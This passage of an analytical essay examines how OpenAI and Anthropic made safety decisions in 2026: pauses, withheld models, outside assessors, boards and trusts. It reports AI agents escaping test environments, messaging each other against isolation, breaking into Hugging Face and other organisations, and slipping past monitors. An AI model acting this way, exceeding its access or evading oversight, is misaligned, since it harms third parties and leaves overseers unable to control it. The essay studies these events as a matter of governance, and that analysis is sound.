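The latest reorganisation came in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Yeniçağ reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had been at OpenAI since 2021 and led its safety work, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had managed safety at the company before, replaced him temporarily. The safety department would report to Mia Glaese, whose role expanded to vice president of research and safety.

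Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the move, saying that combining safety and research was vital because it would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. This is a serious argument, because a safety team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can do little except ask for a delay, whereas one that helps plan the training can prevent problems. Researchers are also more likely to share early, embarrassing results with colleagues than with inspectors from another department.

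The case for independence rests on incentives. For years, American bank regulators advised that people who challenge a model should work separately from those who build it, and Schuett's version of the three lines model puts risk staff outside the research organisation for the same reason. If Glaese is responsible for both research progress and safety, a finding that would delay a model puts those responsibilities in conflict. She may well handle the conflict fairly, but if she decides that a result is not worth raising, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee may never hear of it.

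The Hugging Face incident does not settle the argument. It happened within days of Heidecke's departure, when the new arrangement had barely begun, but Not For Private Gain's timeline shows that OpenAI had noticed agents behaving suspiciously in May and June. The company therefore missed or underestimated the warnings even with a separate safety department.

OpenAI would resolve much of the disagreement by separating the building of safeguards from their evaluation, as the three lines model does. The engineers who build safeguards benefit much more from working alongside the researchers than the evaluators do, and the evaluators are more vulnerable to pressure from a manager with a launch to deliver. OpenAI could keep the engineers under Glaese and have the evaluators report to the head of preparedness, with a right to take their findings directly to Kolter's committee.

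## OpenAI in 2026: who decided on the pauses and the withheld model

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company. OpenAI then paused training twice, released its first model rated Critical, and withheld that model's successor. Safety findings evidently reached somebody with the power to act on them, but it is harder to tell who, because OpenAI mostly announced its decisions in the company's name.

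| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious agent activity to a hacking test but advise against stopping it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests after agents crash an internal server |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
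| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again |
| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI, which announces embedded assessors the same day |

### The warnings before the July breach

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents that should have been confined to a test environment spent roughly two and a half days breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

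OpenAI staff had seen related activity for two months. According to Not For Private Gain, agents supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages on 12 May. A team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

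The advice of 27 June may have been the most important safety decision of the summer, and it came from people responding to an incident rather than reviewing a release. They did not ask for anything, so no executive had to overrule them. If their advice did not reach management or the board, neither had a chance to disagree with it.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the board's Safety and Security Committee about these earlier failures. Some staff knew of a pattern, since one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They might have made the danger clearer to staff, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests.

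OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and it did so only after Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack.

OpenAI then said that the committee would oversee its investigation. OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two of them from METR. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Part-time directors would have found the evidence even harder to review than these full-time specialists did, and the committee had no publicly known dedicated staff.

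### The August pause and restart

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing its training while it adopted new safeguards and rewrote its Preparedness Framework. At the time, Axios reported a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold.

OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to a preliminary finding that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain, usually a severe critic of OpenAI, cites the pause as evidence that the framework still had some effect.

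Management has the final say under the framework, so it probably decided on the pause. The public evidence does not show whether the Safety Advisory Group asked for it, whether the committee pressed for it, or whether Altman would have ordered it anyway. This matters for the next incident because Altman could end a pause that depended on his own judgment whenever he changed his mind, but would need the committee's agreement to end one it had required.

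OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, before it had finished rewriting the framework. This did not necessarily break its promise to stop developing a Critical model until the rewrite was finished, because the run may have been for a model other than Astra. But whoever approved the restart had to judge the safeguards without the promised written standard.

### Releasing a model rated Critical

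OpenAI formally classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September. The company began releasing it on 3 September, according to the news agency AFP. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities.

OpenAI's protections included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of its weights and additional monitoring. These are sensible, and restricting the most dangerous abilities is a reasonable alternative to withholding the whole model. But someone had to decide that these protections were enough for a model at the highest risk level.

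The committee had the power to halt the release. Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays, but he said this in May, so we can't tell from his testimony what it did about Astra. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee uses its powers. This would be especially useful for Astra because it would show whether the directors approved the release, and so accepted a very unusual risk, or only received a briefing, in which case they may not have realised that they could refuse. Paul Christiano, the committee's alignment researcher, joined the board six days after the release began.

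Some decisions that affected Astra's safety came much earlier. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumour that the model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run, but harder to monitor. If this is true, OpenAI's researchers made a safety decision when they chose the technique, perhaps months before anyone reviewed the finished model. A committee that examines only the release would have to accept their choice or ask them to start again.

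### A June intrusion that became public in September

Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The BBC and the New York Times covered such incidents on 23 September.

Before a company can warn the owner of a hacked system, it has to notice the intrusion, decide that it is serious, and get approval from someone who can speak for the company. Each step can cause delay. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has reviewed its agents' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If that review uncovered the June intrusion, then poor monitoring caused the first part of the delay, and better escalation could have shortened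 only the rest.

In those weeks, OpenAI paused training, restarted it and released Astra. If safety staff already knew that an agent had entered a government system, the people approving those decisions needed to know too. Otherwise, management restarted training without knowing everything its agents had already done.

Technical staff can understandably be slow to escalate an incident like this. A researcher may see one odd log entry among thousands. Contacting a foreign government also involves lawyers and senior executives, who may want a full explanation before they admit anything. A fixed deadline would help, such as requiring staff to report any suspected intrusion to the risk executive and the committee within a day, even if they expect it to be harmless.

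OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 September, when it published a framework for disclosing such incidents. It promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. That is a good rule for OpenAI, whose staff saw agents exchanging messages in May and did not understand why it mattered. But the rule covers what OpenAI tells outsiders, and directors also need one for what staff must tell them.

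CNA adds that other AI companies have also disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

### The second pause

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again on 20 September. It later said it did so because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* instead linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had entered government websites. The dates favour OpenAI's explanation, because the pause began three days before the press reports about government systems. Executives may still have had both problems in mind.

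The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October. Inference means running a model, so the pause had restricted OpenAI's own staff from using these models as well as training them. In the invented Larch example, the safety team asked for something similar and the request was easy to lose, whereas somebody at OpenAI was willing to slow the company's own research for 11 days.

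OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its restrictions. It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could do so with more effort.

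The tests were a serious attempt to find weaknesses, and they found some. But OpenAI designed the safeguards, chose the tests and decided when the results were good enough. Outsiders could not question the decision at the time because OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

A day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified this.

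### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont reports that the company's researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

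This is the clearest case in 2026 of a technical finding changing an OpenAI release decision. A named safety manager explained it publicly, whereas the company announced the August pause. But Jain's statement does not show that she made the decision. She may have had a decisive say, or Altman may have decided and left her to explain. The committee could have ordered the same delay, but Beaumont attributes the delay simply to OpenAI.

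The episode is some evidence in favour of OpenAI's July reorganisation, which put safety under an executive who also oversees research. Critics of such arrangements worry that companies will put research goals ahead of safety findings, and OpenAI did not do so here. But this was a fairly easy test. OpenAI had just paused training, Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A safety team would find it harder to prevail if a rival had just released a better model and nobody outside the company was paying attention.

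The announcement also covered only the release. OpenAI resumed training and running its frontier models internally three days later, so employees may have kept working with a model that the public could not use.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

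The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would violate the state's unfair competition law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a large number of people. Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 restructuring agreement, so the case may not determine whether the committee did what was expected of it under that agreement.

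According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but even minor cases should have given OpenAI's managers many chances to notice that its test environments were unreliable.

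The complaint blames the Hugging Face attack on a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks, and kept testing despite evidence that its protections were inadequate. It also describes an attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

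OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI's account implies that it mainly needs better technology, while Bonta's implies that it needs managers who stop a test when warnings appear. The events of 27 June support Bonta on this point, since staff had found the connection and the test continued.

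However, attributing the decisions to "culture" leaves it unclear who made them. The complaint's opening allegations refer to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", even though the Foundation's committee exists to restrain the company. To decide which of the two needs reform, a court would have to find out whether directors knew of the warnings and did nothing, or never heard about them.

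The court case could produce that evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Internal emails and committee papers would be far more informative than public statements, but a settlement before trial could keep them private.

California complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

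The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the company, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect its decisions much more than the fines would.

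Four nonprofits filed a separate suit in November against OpenAI and four other AI developers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several of the same incidents and also seeks court orders.

### Four outside assessors

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access to some of its models, records and staff. OpenAI said the arrangement also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

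| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no public results on models used only internally |
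| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The assessors could catch problems that a review just before release would miss, because the investigation described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, tests and internal deployment. Four months is also much longer than the six days that the outside researchers had after the Hugging Face breach. The directors can read Apollo's public reports themselves, which gives them some information that management has not summarised.

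But Altman had promised more in September, when he said, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance, and it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team.

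These limits would have mattered in the summer. An assessor who could read internal messages in May might have seen staff discussing agents that communicated with one another, and asked what the staff were doing about it. Under the new terms, an assessor would have to know whom to ask, and could ask only people on OpenAI's list.

METR's assignment is also narrower than it had wanted. In October it proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by a developer's models, ideally with access to code and infrastructure similar to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

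OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for oversight and for resolving disputes. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, cover two likely disputes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

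This right to describe its own limits is Apollo's main protection. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an embarrassing fact, Apollo cannot force it to, but can make the refusal embarrassing. That should work reasonably well if the press and the attorneys general read the reports closely. It would work less well inside the company, where an employee who wants to report a problem cannot know in advance whether OpenAI will allow it to become public.

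OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. The dismissed researchers may be inclined to judge OpenAI harshly, but they know better than most people what access an assessor needs. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may give remaining staff another reason to be careful about speaking to assessors.

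OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that the company would not decide much of what a truly independent investigation covers. That standard is demanding for a voluntary pilot, and OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, but an auditor who examines only what management selects can give only limited assurance.

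The four assessors will examine models, tests and monitors, but thezvi points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They may therefore never learn why staff let a test continue in June or who approved the August restart. Transluce may get closer to answering these questions, because it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

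## Anthropic: the responsible scaling officer, the board and the trust

Anthropic is more specific about who makes safety decisions than OpenAI, which leaves most of them to "management". Under Anthropic's frontier safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since.

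### The officer's duties

The responsible scaling officer is a member of staff who makes sure that Anthropic carries out the policy. The officer has six listed duties:

- Propose changes to the policy when it needs them.
- Approve decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments.
- Check that major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy a model, are consistent with the policy.
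- Oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources.
- Receive reports of possible breaches and deal with them.
- Decide how to interpret and apply the policy where its meaning is open.

The second duty gives the officer the power to approve, not just advise, which is more authority than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives its head of preparedness. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision together, so a launch presumably needs both to agree. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement, and it does not stop the chief executive from replacing an officer who keeps refusing.

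Anthropic has given the post of responsible scaling officer to its founders. Sam McCandlish held it until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him. Kaplan had about 242 million shares on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the price Anthropic set for its November share offering, they are worth roughly $20 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so the personal gain is smaller than that figure suggests.

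Bank regulators wanted people who challenge a model to have influence, and a founder has plenty because colleagues will find it hard to ignore him. But his incentives are worse, because a long delay would hold back a company he helped to build. He may also have trouble seeing its models as an outsider would.

### What the board approves and what it only hears about

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Staff experts draft the report and ask colleagues to criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then approve it and decide on any resulting plans for development or release.

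| Matter | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow | Decide | Hears afterwards | Hears afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Approve first | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Propose | Must approve | Gives its views |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Select | Gives its views | Must approve |
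| Extra outside review of a Risk Report | Arrange it | No stated role | Can require it |

The directors receive the staff's criticism along with the report, so they can learn about an objection even if the executives rejected it. In the Larch example, they received one vague sentence. But the directors don't vote on ordinary reports, so they would have to use their general powers over management to reverse the decision.

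However, the board and the trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if an argument about what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays "a major role" in it. The argument is that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models would create most of it anyway. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role was major. It will probably be the two executives, who can avoid needing approval from the board and the trust by concluding that Anthropic's safeguards are good enough on their own.

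Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, but it does publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. A model like Larch could have edited a lot of code before the analysis was due.

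Anthropic must arrange an outside review of the report if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outside expert would need. The reviewers get the report within a week of when the directors do and have 30 days to comment, so the board and the trust may reach their own view first. Anthropic hopes that the reviewers will eventually comment first.

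The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The policy gives this committee no decisions of its own, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt a release.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. In late 2023 the trust elected one of the five directors, and a spokesperson quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* expected it to elect three of the five eventually. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that by the time Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, the trust held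 a single Class T share that elects four of seven directors. The share gives the trust no claim on profits and generally no vote on anything else.

The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. They decide by majority how to vote the share. Ordinary investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, and they have no say over the four directors the trust elects.

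The trust is meant to have five members, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Standard reports that its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Shah among the first trustees, along with Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, was another early trustee.

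In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-offering document, the blogger thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This is a fair worry, because the trust has to approve any Risk Report that relies on marginal risk. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly, and they can ask for an outside review, but they need to know enough to recognise when they should.

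The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can elect and remove its four directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes this power as the trust's route to influence. A determined trust could choose directors who would dismiss the chief executive.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. She seems right that the board has the legal power, since a majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive. But Israel may be right in practice, because a board that dismissed Dario Amodei, one of the seven founders,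 would face the other six, who would still control most of the shareholder vote and probably have the loyalty of much of the staff.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. On thezvi's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

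This arrangement puts into legal form what happened informally at OpenAI, where nearly all the staff backed Altman against the directors. A respectable argument for it is that five trustees could make a terrible mistake, and somebody should be able to correct it. But it means the trust can restrain the founders only while enough employees agree with the trustees.

The board's independence has other limits. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust, which was meant to make the board more independent, controls so many board seats.

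### Activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how Anthropic handled a finding under an earlier version of the policy. That version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if, for example, it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

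From October 2024, Anthropic's testers had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the danger threshold before the company could use lighter safeguards. If they could not, the company had to assume the higher risk.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the report released with the model, describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans made with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those made with only the internet. The result was too close to the threshold for Anthropic to rule out that the model had crossed it, but it did not prove that the model had.

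One technical team tested the model and wrote up the results, and a second team independently criticised them. Both sets of findings went to the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive, who made the decision. On 22 May Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers) and tighter security for the model's weights.

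On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, a kind of change that needed the board's approval. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned in the policy's changelog that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model.

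The argument is plausible for biological weapons, since one thief adds little to the danger if thousands of users can already misuse the model. Still, Anthropic wrote its own security standard, made it easier to meet just before it had to meet it, and judged for itself that it had complied.

Opus 4 is a good example of technical staff changing the terms of a release on uncertain evidence. It did not test whether the officer would stop a release, because the safeguards were ready. If they had not been ready, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force would have required the company to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, and the chief executive and the officer would have had to decide what counted as acceptable.

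### What version 3.0 gave up

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 dropped that general pledge.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this could leave the world less safe.

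Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

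The most likely situation is probably a third one, in which several companies have similar models, some are more careful than others, and nobody is sure who is ahead. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

The definition of "highly capable" narrows the commitment further. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates so much, probably because AI is doing the research, that one year brings as much progress as two did before. For example, if progress normally multiplied the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, it would now have to multiply that scale by about 9 × 9 = 81.

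In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to define. Someone must now decide whether progress has doubled and why, and the responsible scaling officer's job is to interpret the policy.

One objection to version 3.0 is that it leaves the officer with less to enforce. Under the old policy, the officer could tell the chief executive that the safeguards were inadequate and that the company had promised to stop in that case. The officer can still refuse to approve a model, but now has to argue from judgment instead of pointing to that promise, and the chief executive can reply that a rival is about to release something worse. An employee who wants to report a breach has a similar difficulty, because continuing without adequate safeguards does not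 necessarily break the new policy.

The old rules had problems too. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. A pledge to pause at a threshold restrains executives much less if they also decide, on unclear evidence, that the model has not reached it.

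Anthropic had also loosened inconvenient rules before. Its first yearly review found that it had finished one round of tests three days late under a three-month schedule. The company extended the schedule to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It may well have been right, but an officer who can propose changes to a rule can do that instead of enforcing it.

Version 3.0 and its later revisions give the board and the trust more information and authority. Directors and trustees get regular Risk Reports, both bodies must approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk, and in April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews. The company has replaced a promise about what it would do with more information about its current activities. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how the directors and trustees act on what they read, because no written rule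 specifies when they should act.

### The 2026 test incidents

According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In response, the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers.

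Anthropic described the halt and the training pause in an August post under the company's name, which leaves it unclear who ordered them. The policy gives decisions about developing models to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, so they are the most likely to have ordered the training pause. Moving 150 engineers requires executive authority over several departments. None of these steps needed approval from the board or the trust.

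The policy is also poorly suited to incidents like these. Its four thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and automated research, but none is specific to hacking. A badly configured test might not break any commitment in the policy, in which case the duty to notify the board promptly about a serious breach would not apply. The executives may still have told the directors at once, but by choice or under some other rule.

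### Reporting a breach, and resigning

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can take the report to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This precaution is sensible because the officer approves models and would otherwise investigate complaints about those approvals.

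The company promises to investigate reports, document its findings and protect the person who reported. The board receives a quarterly summary of reports, including those the company could not substantiate, and should hear promptly about any that prove true and involve a serious safety risk. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse anyone.

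However, staff can report only what they can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared the full Risk Report with every employee who had regular clearance. It now has to share the full report with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with a few passages removed. thezvi puts the total staff at about 5,300. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive for a company growing this fast. Limiting access is a reasonable protection against theft, but it leaves fewer people who could notice an error.

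Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so the warning probably cost him money. The reporting channel would not have been much use for this concern because it handles breaches of the policy, and someone who thinks Anthropic is endangering everyone while following the policy has no breach to report.

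Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This protects people like Coxon, but the company still loses a worried researcher, and the remaining staff may be slightly less likely to object next time.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to slow down. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). As a first step, he committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company.

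On 15 October, Anthropic began an arrangement under which six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment, so an evaluator who hears about a strange test result from staff can ask to see the logs. This arrangement is closer to what Amodei promised than the terms OpenAI later gave its assessors.

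METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks a removal is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed information.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is another evaluator, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports early talks with several more, including Hugging Face.

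Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need employee-level access, because tests of a final model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does such testing itself.

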